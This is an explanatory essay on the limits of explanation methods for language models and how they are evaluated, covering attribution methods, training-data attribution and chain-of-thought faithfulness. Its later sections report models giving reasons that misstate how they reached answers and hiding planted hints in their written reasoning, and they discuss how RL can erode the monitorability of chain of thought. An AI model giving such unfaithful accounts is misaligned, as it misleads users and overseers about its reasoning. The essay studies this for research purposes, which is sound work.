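# The limits of explanation methods for large language models and of the ways to evaluate them

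## What counts as an explanation of a language model, and what would uniform evaluation require?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Developers write a training procedure and run it on a very large body of text, which produces billions of numbers, the model's weights, that predict well. Nobody writes the rules by which the model makes its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of these models, observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

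People who depend on a model's output often want to know what it was based on. A doctor might want to know which symptoms led to a suggested diagnosis, and some laws require organisations to explain automated decisions. An explanation method is any procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output, or of how it computes. Researchers have developed many such methods under the headings of "explainability" and "interpretability", terms that some authors distinguish and others use interchangeably (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, *Explainability of Large Language Models*, 2025). The field has no agreed way to tell whether an account is right, or whether it is better than one from a different method. That would require uniform evaluation, a shared procedure that gives explanations from different methods, models and tasks comparable scores that any competent evaluator can reproduce.

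### From tokens to a probability

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The numbers that the network computes from there on are its activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, which means that the activations pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. This is how the numbers at "is" can come to carry something about Dallas.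 The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately, using a large collection of simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to what was already there. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and we leave out some rescaling, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

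The final activations are the original token numbers plus everything the layers added. A last table of weights converts the activations at the final position into a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The software selects a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

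Anyone who holds the weights can check every one of these steps, but that is not yet an explanation, mainly because it only repeats the computation. It establishes that "Austin" got the highest score, but not whether the network worked out that Dallas is in Texas or reproduced a sentence from its training data. Looking at individual neurons helps less than one might hope, because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns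 "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Three ways to get an explanation

The oldest approach traces an output back to the model's input or training data. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For the Dallas prompt, we would expect high numbers for "Dallas" and "capital" and a low one for "Fact". Other methods trace outputs to the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the influence function, which estimates how the trained model would differ if a single training example had been given more weight. All these methods address how much a word or document mattered, but they don't explain what the network did with the word.

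Another method is to ask the model to explain itself. It can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or account for the answer afterwards (a self-explanation). These explanations are easy to read and can contain much broader claims than a list of scores can, up to a full account of how the answer came about. But the model generates them through the same next-token process as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they are accurate.

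A third family analyses the internals. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts, or for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. They can then interfere with what they have found. Lindsey and colleagues located activity that represented Texas in the Dallas prompt, replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, and got "Sacramento". That supports a causal claim about the computation, namely that the model reached "Austin" at least partly by way of Texas. (Partly, because they also found signs of a more direct shortcut running alongside.)

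An evaluator's access to the model determines which of these methods they can use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where evaluators can send queries and see outputs, from white-box access, where they can also see activations and gradients and can retrain the model. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities of output tokens. Asking the model to explain itself needs only black-box access, although developers do not always show outsiders the chain of thought. Some feature attribution also needs only queries, since an evaluator can delete words and see how the answer changes, though token probabilities make this more precise. Attribution methods that use gradients need white-box access. Tracing an output to training examples generally requires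 the training data as well as white-box access. Analysing the internals requires seeing activations and being able to alter them. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, so they cannot run most of the methods that can support the strongest claims.

### One output or general behaviour

A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the model said "Austin", while a global explanation covers a general behavior, such as how the model recalls capitals. The two call for different evidence. These scopes match only loosely with types of method. Atakishiyev and colleagues do something close to matching them when they divide the field into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. But Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort two dozen methods by scope and put one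 mechanistic technique under "local" and another under "global". Barez and colleagues find the same split within circuit research, where some researchers look for the components that reproduce a capability across a whole dataset of prompts and others trace how the network handled one prompt. Most circuit methods account for one token at a time, and the harder problem of explaining a long answer is still largely unsolved.

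Generalizing from local explanations to global ones is error-prone, because an account can fit every case anyone has examined and still be wrong about how the model behaves in general. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and writes "El doctor", the masculine form. Analysts find a neuron that causes the masculine article. In this example, every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might be tracking either the profession or male referents. If it tracks the profession, the model is inferring gender from the job, but if it tracks male referents, the model need not be. Only inputs from outside the data, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, could separate the two readings.

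### Faithful and plausible

The most important distinction for judging any of these accounts is between plausibility and faithfulness. It comes from natural language processing, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

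For example, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers' analysis of the model's internals showed that one pathway estimated the sum at around 92, while a parallel one worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the two combined to give 95. They found no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do addition by being trained to predict the next token correctly.

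The judgment that the model's written account is unfaithful relies on a second explanation, based on the network's internals, which has its own limits. Lindsey and colleagues study the model through a more readable stand-in that only approximates it, and they say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. In this case the internal evidence seems a good deal more credible than the model's own account, but there is no third source to check both against.

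How a model adds two numbers has little practical consequence. Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge would have less reason to be suspicious than with no explanation.

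### What uniform evaluation would need

Evaluating explanations can be compared with testing a model's accuracy, where an evaluator runs the model on questions with an answer key and counts the share it gets right. Accuracy tests have well-known problems. Barez and colleagues point out that even one copy of the questions in the training data can inflate the score. A model can also be right for bad reasons, which is much of why people want explanations. Lee and colleagues recall, for example, that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another could often succeed when they saw only one of the two. But two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should get about the same number, and they agree on what it measures.

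Evaluating explanations uniformly would require a common form of claim, a common measure, ground truth or an accepted substitute, repeatable scores, and a threshold for "good enough".

The common form of claim is the least obvious of these. A multiple-choice answer can simply be marked right or wrong, but an explanation may be a number for each word, a paragraph of prose, a labelled pattern of activity, or a graph. One way to make explanations comparable is to turn each into a prediction that could fail, about how the output will change if a particular word, stated reason or component is removed. Lee and colleagues want something like this when they insist that claims about a model's workings be falsifiable. They echo an older complaint that heat maps and visualisations often feed intuition without making a testable claim. The conversion requires judgement, because a paragraph of reasoning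 contains many claims and somebody has to decide which ones to test. Even two circuits for the same behaviour may not be directly comparable, because one researcher's units are whole layers and another's are single neurons.

Barez and colleagues describe a field with no common measure, in which each method has its own. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, by how well they reconstruct the original activations and how few features they use. They judge circuits by how much of the behaviour the circuit alone can reproduce, and steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations, by how far the output shifts. All three can steer a model, but these scores do not show which does it best. The survey proposes five shared dimensions, including faithfulness, completeness and stability. This is progress, but its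 recommended metrics still differ by method, so "completeness" means reconstruction for an autoencoder and coverage of concepts for a probe (a small classifier that tests what information the activations hold). The proposal also covers only methods that look inside the network. Even metrics within a single family may disagree, as Yang and colleagues call the consistency between existing faithfulness metrics questionable.

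The lack of ground truth is probably the deepest difficulty. Some datasets record what people consider the right explanation. In one on hate speech, annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and researchers score a model's explanation by its overlap with those highlights. This score measures plausibility, because it tests agreement with people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out user performance as a test of faithfulness. In their hypothetical, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, although every highlight gave a false account of what the model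 did.

Without ground truth, researchers have fallen back on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three behind the tests in use when they wrote:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

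Each of these assumptions supports a test. Under the first, for example, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically. But Lee and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that identical behaviour can come from radically different mechanisms. If they are right, this test would count a method as unfaithful for correctly reporting a difference. The independence assumption looks no safer, because in the Dallas prompt the word "capital" does little to produce "Austin" without a place to apply it to. Evaluators need good reason to accept a substitute for ground truth, and these assumptions are at best rough guides.

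Repeatable scores are hard to get. Many methods for analysing a model's internals involve training a further network, and the results can vary with the random seed and with settings that ought not to matter. Barez and colleagues say that researchers often underreport this variation. Some methods also depend on human effort. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to analyse a prompt of only tens of words. Part of that work is grouping features by hand and naming them, so two careful analysts could well draw different diagrams from the same data. Outsiders cannot repeat a white-box analysis through a black-box interface, and they cannot repeat any analysis once the developer has replaced the model with a new version.

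Uniform evaluation also needs a threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it has to omit something, and a determined critic can always find an input where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that researchers were spending too much effort on such counterexamples. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked instead for graded scores and a way to say when a method is sufficiently faithful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still list arbitrary thresholds among the limitations of their own framework. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Whether that is enough depends on what the remainder contains. A missing fifth may not matter much to a researcher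 studying how models add, but it could contain the hidden behaviour that someone else is checking for.

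## Can an output be traced to input words, source passages or training data?

Feature attribution assigns a word in the input a number for how much it mattered. "How much it mattered" can mean several different things, and the number can be positive under one meaning and negative under another, so the number isn't necessarily easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning or a circuit diagram.

Consider an invented model that reads a short review and gives it a score for "positive". An evaluator runs it on the phrase "not good" and on every shorter version of the phrase:

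| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

The most direct method is to delete one word at a time, which researchers call occlusion or leave-one-out. Deleting "not" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" gets $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. Deleting "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets $-0.3$. By this method, both words made the review look less positive.

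### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are words. We start with no words, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score. If "not" is added first, it changes the score by $-0.1$, and "good" then changes it by $-0.3$. If "good" is added first, it changes the score by $+0.4$, and "not" then changes it by $-0.8$. Averaging over the two orders gives $-0.45$ for "not" and $+0.05$ for "good".

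In general, if $N$ is the set of $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the score when the model sees only the words in $S$, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

So "good" counts against a positive score under deletion and for it under Shapley values, though both calculations are correct. Deletion measures the effect of "good" in this phrase by removing it. The Shapley value averages that effect with the effect of "good" on its own, which is strongly positive. The Shapley values also add up to $-0.45 + 0.05 = -0.4$, the difference between the score for the phrase and the score for no words. The deletion scores add up to $-1.1$, which doesn't correspond to anything in the table.

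*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of giving each feature an additive score has three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem applies only once someone has defined $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so it does not prove that SHAP is the right method. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP uses the average output over values the missing features might have taken. Software often estimates that average as if the features were independent, although words in a sentence depend on one another.

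Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had earlier proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single input. For text, it works as follows:

1. Delete random sets of words from the input to make many damaged copies.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
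4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, using at most a fixed number of words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the importance scores. The weighting in step 3 can change the sign of a score. If we fit all four versions of "not good" with equal weights, "not" gets $-0.45$ and "good" gets $+0.05$, the same as Shapley. If we give the empty version zero weight, because it is furthest from the original, they get $-0.8$ and $-0.3$, the same as deletion. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes this regression return Shapley values for any number of words, and they describe LIME's own choice as heuristic.

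### Integrated gradients and attention

Someone with white-box access can use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as the numbers that represent a token change. A plain gradient takes little compute, but it can miss an input that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and accounts for the whole rise.

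Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For text, the reference usually replaces each token's numbers with zeros. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For "not good", if we interpolate between the four known scores in the simplest smooth way, integrated gradients match the Shapley values and the plain gradient matches deletion.

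That match does not always hold. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference value for both is zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1 because it limits the result, while Shapley values give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients were the natural choice given certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired those claims with four different sets of axioms, but an evaluator still has to decide whether an attribution method should satisfy them.

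Attention weights are easy to get, because a transformer computes them anyway to decide how much each position takes from earlier tokens, but they are limited evidence of which input words influenced an output. A large weight doesn't show what later layers did with the information, and every layer has many sets of attention weights, which an analyst has to combine somehow.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance averaged below 0.5 on every dataset, and only about 0.1 on one. They could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network's attention fell heavily on "waste", but moving it to words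 such as "was" gave the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined, and that the artificial attention patterns did badly on a simple diagnostic test they had designed. Their reply shows that Jain and Wallace had not ruled attention out as an explanation, but it does not show that attention works as one. For transformers, the evidence so far is discouraging. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that scores from attention alone did notably worse on text than SHAP or gradient methods.

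### What gets harder with a large language model

The most obvious problem is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the tokens, so $n$ tokens take $2^n$ evaluations. "Not good" took four, but 20 tokens take about a million and 40 take about a trillion. Practitioners therefore estimate the values by sampling some of the subsets or treating neighbouring tokens as one unit.

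Tracing a generated answer is also difficult because a language model makes a separate prediction for every token, rather than outputting a single score to explain as a sentiment classifier does. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens already written.

An analyst could explain one token or the whole answer, and could credit the prompt alone or also the model's own earlier words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how much the explanation depends on these choices. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, its earlier words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but a user who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from should be told "black".

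Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a small open model as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the attribution, the question 25 percent, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10 percent. The rest went to formatting markers, which carry almost no content. Someone debugging a false statement in a summary could see little weight on the source document and conclude that the document did not cause the error. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Restricting attribution to the prompt changed about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens. Switching between a token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability also reordered the prompt tokens, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, although all three express the model's preference for the same token.

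The reference input is also arbitrary. A row of zeros is not a neutral sentence, and probably did not appear in the network's training. Deleting words instead leaves broken text, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a model's response to broken text may have little to do with how it processed the original. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, ReAgent, which replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures how the score changes. This keeps the text natural, but the result depends on which replacements are used. For example, "good" would look unimportant if it were replaced with "great", but might not if it were replaced with "terrible".

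Integrated gradients has a further problem with mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The selection can switch abruptly along the path from the reference to the input. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the attribution scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output score. In Nguyen's tests, the typical gap was 56 percent of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121 percent with 50, and 47 percent with 200. Holding the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17 percent at 200 steps.

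Finally, a list with one number per word cannot show how words interact. In the invented example, "not" alone changes the score by $-0.1$ and "good" alone by $+0.4$, which would predict 0.8 for the phrase. The actual score is 0.1, so the interaction accounts for $-0.7$. Shapley values split this equally between the two words, which is the only reason "good" ends up near zero. Some extensions of SHAP report the interaction separately, which is more informative. But 300 tokens form 44,850 pairs, and negation, sarcasm or a multi-step instruction can involve more than two words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead, and proves that group scores can represent some simple functions that scores for single features cannot.

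### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers also compared six methods on a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the 11 top-ranked words held the same rank in both lists. Some pairs agreed more on looser measures. Two gradient methods, for example, shared 61 percent of their top words when rank was ignored. In a separate survey, people had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

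Similar disagreements still occur. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model that predicts loan defaults from tabular data. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A language model then wrote a prose explanation from only the top four features, so the choice of method could change the reasons a reader saw.

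Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input or what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because they answer different questions. This account fits the "not good" example but not some other cases, where attributions differ for reasons unrelated to the question being asked, such as the random seed used in training. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on text classifiers, including on artificial strings of full stops and commas, and argues that methods can favour particular words or positions in ways that vary with the seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that light retraining of a language model reversed the attention ranking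 of 14.5 percent of neighbouring token pairs.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compared eight methods on a film-review classifier and found that the best one depended on the measure. DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, scored best on faithfulness, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP agreed best with the words that people had highlighted. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tested larger models, up to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and reports that integrated gradients and attention often got low or even negative faithfulness scores. The method that the paper proposes scored best, but faithfulness metrics have serious problems.

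### What an attribution cannot reveal

The most important negative result is about what a user can infer from an attribution, even one computed perfectly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how changing one feature would affect the output, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output goes up" and "the output goes down".

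The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the reference. Linear here means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any decision rule based on such a method satisfies

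$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Both refer to the worst case among the models in question. Using a coin flip to decide whether to keep or reject the hypothesis reaches the same bound.

With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the reference inputs. We can give that average, and so the attribution, any value we like by changing the model far from $x$ while leaving it the same near $x$. A model that is rising at $x$ can therefore get the same attribution as one that is falling there. Linearity extends the argument to many features.

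The proof assumes that the reference inputs include values outside the range the user is asking about, which they nearly always do. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and attribution works for them.

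Bilodeau and colleagues proved the theorem for features that vary continuously and say that it extends to features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover SHAP scores for words. The same failure can still occur. Suppose a second invented model scores 0.5 for no words, 0.05 for "not", 0.55 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Its Shapley values are again $-0.45$ for "not" and $+0.05$ for "good", so nobody could use them to tell the two models apart. Yet deleting "good" from "not good" lowers the second model's score by 0.05 and raises the original model's score by 0.3.

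A worst-case result may not matter much if ordinary training never produces the models it depends on, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. They did not test language models, where attributions may be more informative.

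### Uses that survive

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, detecting over 90 percent of real cases with no false alarms. Questions about text can require far fewer evaluations. For example, one extra run shows whether removing "good" would change a particular output. Plain gradients are also reliable for small enough changes, but a user can rarely change a word that slightly.

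Attribution can still suggest things to test. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. They could confirm this without trusting LIME, because "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

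Something similar works for language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied failures on realistic benchmarks by asking which input tokens favoured the wrong next token over a specific alternative, using a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. In 60 failures, masking about two top-ranked tokens on average was enough to stop the model from making the error. Nguyen found that deleting tokens in the order given by integrated gradients had more effect than deleting them in a random order for 91 percent of the outputs tested, even though the scores did not add up properly. The rankings clearly contain information about what the model is sensitive to. But masking a token can change an answer for many reasons, including that the question no longer makes sense, so stopping an error this way doesn't establish why the model made it.

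### Tracing an answer to a source passage

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the retrieved passages into the prompt. The features can then be whole passages or sentences instead of tokens, which makes the problem much smaller, since ten passages have only 1,024 subsets.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, is essentially LIME for passages. It removes random sets of sources, recalculates the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients. Each set takes roughly one pass through the language model, which scores the existing answer instead of writing a new one. To check the result, an evaluator removes the top-ranked passages and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Nguyen stresses that this check should use the original answer, since the effect on a new answer is a different quantity.

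Deleting one passage at a time can miss the influence of passages that repeat the same information. Suppose an answer has probability 0.1 with no sources and 0.9 with either or both of two passages that state the same fact. Deleting each passage in turn gives both a score of zero, while Shapley values give each 0.4. A passage can also influence an answer indirectly. If it shaped the first sentence and that sentence shaped the second, an analysis that holds the first sentence fixed will understate the passage's contribution to the second. Nguyen describes CAGE, a newer method that tries to account for this by including influence among generated tokens.

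Influence is also different from support. A passage may fully support a statement that the model would have made anyway from what it learned in training, in which case removing the passage changes nothing. An accurate citation lets a reader verify the statement, but an investigator who wants to know whether a planted document changed the answer needs a measure of influence.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

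If the answer came from training, the ideal experiment would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again, and see what changes. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on an example $z$, meaning how badly it predicts that example. For a training set of $m$ examples, the estimated increase in the loss on an output $z'$ after removing $z$ is

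$$\Delta L(z') \approx \frac{1}{m}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The two gradients show how changes to the weights would affect the model's predictions of $z'$ and of $z$. If they point in similar directions, learning from $z$ also helped the model predict $z'$. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse accounts for the loss rising much less when the weights move in some directions than in others.

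For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers use approximations, but they still need a gradient for every training document they want to consider. The derivation also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which large language models generally don't reach. Researchers can check an estimate directly by retraining without the supposedly influential documents and comparing the result with the estimate. This is practical for small models or a short round of additional training, but hardly for a frontier model. Removing a single document usually changes so little that random variation between training runs hides the effect, so the check works better with groups of documents.

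Methods that need less computation look for training documents that resemble the output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds, which measure similarity by gradients, activations inside the model, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model) or shared words. Methods of the same kind largely agreed, but methods of different kinds were not reliable substitutes. Word overlap tended to pick out superficial features of the prompt, while similarity of activations seemed to capture patterns of behaviour. The agreement within each kind is weak evidence of accuracy, since methods that define similarity in the same way can share the same errors. An investigator looking for the source of a harmful behaviour could get a different list of documents from each kind of method, and would have to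 retrain the model without those documents to find out which of them, if any, had caused it.

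## Does a model's own account of its reasoning explain its answer?

Attribution scores rank words or documents but don't show what the model did with them. A model's own account can describe every step from question to answer, but its accuracy depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Before or after the answer

Suppose a model receives a question $x$, samples an answer $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$, and then samples an explanation $e$ from $p(e \mid x, y)$. The explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer came first. It could still be accurate, since attention lets the network use activations from earlier positions, including those that produced the answer. But ordinary training favours plausibility over accuracy, because the model learns to imitate the many human explanations in its training text, and the people who rate its responses can judge only whether an explanation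 sounds right. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had worked out another way, which is probably a result of this training.

A chain of thought $c$ comes before the answer, so the model draws $c$ from $p(c \mid x)$ and then $y$ from $p(y \mid x, c)$. The text can therefore influence the answer, and on hard problems the answer often has to depend on it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result and build on it when generating later tokens. Dhoot describes a related pattern across eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but when a hint took real computation to use, they had to write the computation out.

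However, the answer still depends on the question $x$ as well as on the written reasoning $c$. A network can compute an answer from $x$ alone and write reasoning that ends in that answer, and the text may look the same whether or not the reasoning affected the answer.

Training a model to give correct answers does little to make its stated reasoning accurate. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they respond, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes whatever text came before a correct answer more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an accurate chain and an inaccurate one earn the same reward if both lead to the correct answer. Reasoning sometimes becomes more informative as a side effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free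 Gift*, looked for this effect across several model families and found that it was not universal and depended strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity.

Developers could reward the reasoning text as well, but they cannot check it against what the network did, so they would have to reward text that looks right. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for when this is safe. If text that scores well also helps the model reach a correct output, the reasoning stays useful. If the rewards for the text and the output conflict, the text can stop being informative. The framework predicted how informative the reasoning would be in two test settings, one of which required the model to track a series of coin flips.

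### The hint test

Nobody can list everything that influenced an answer. The hint test gets around this by planting one influence and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options as a target and ask again, with a hint that favours it. The hint might be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
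3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the target.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last check. If a model chose A at first and C after reading the professor's opinion, the opinion presumably caused the change. If its reasoning for C then mentions only chemistry, a reader will misunderstand why it chose C.

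Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, two leading models of the time, 13 kinds of reasoning problem from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the correct option was always A, and others suggested an answer outright. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote explanations that supported the wrong answers without mentioning the cues that had led to them.

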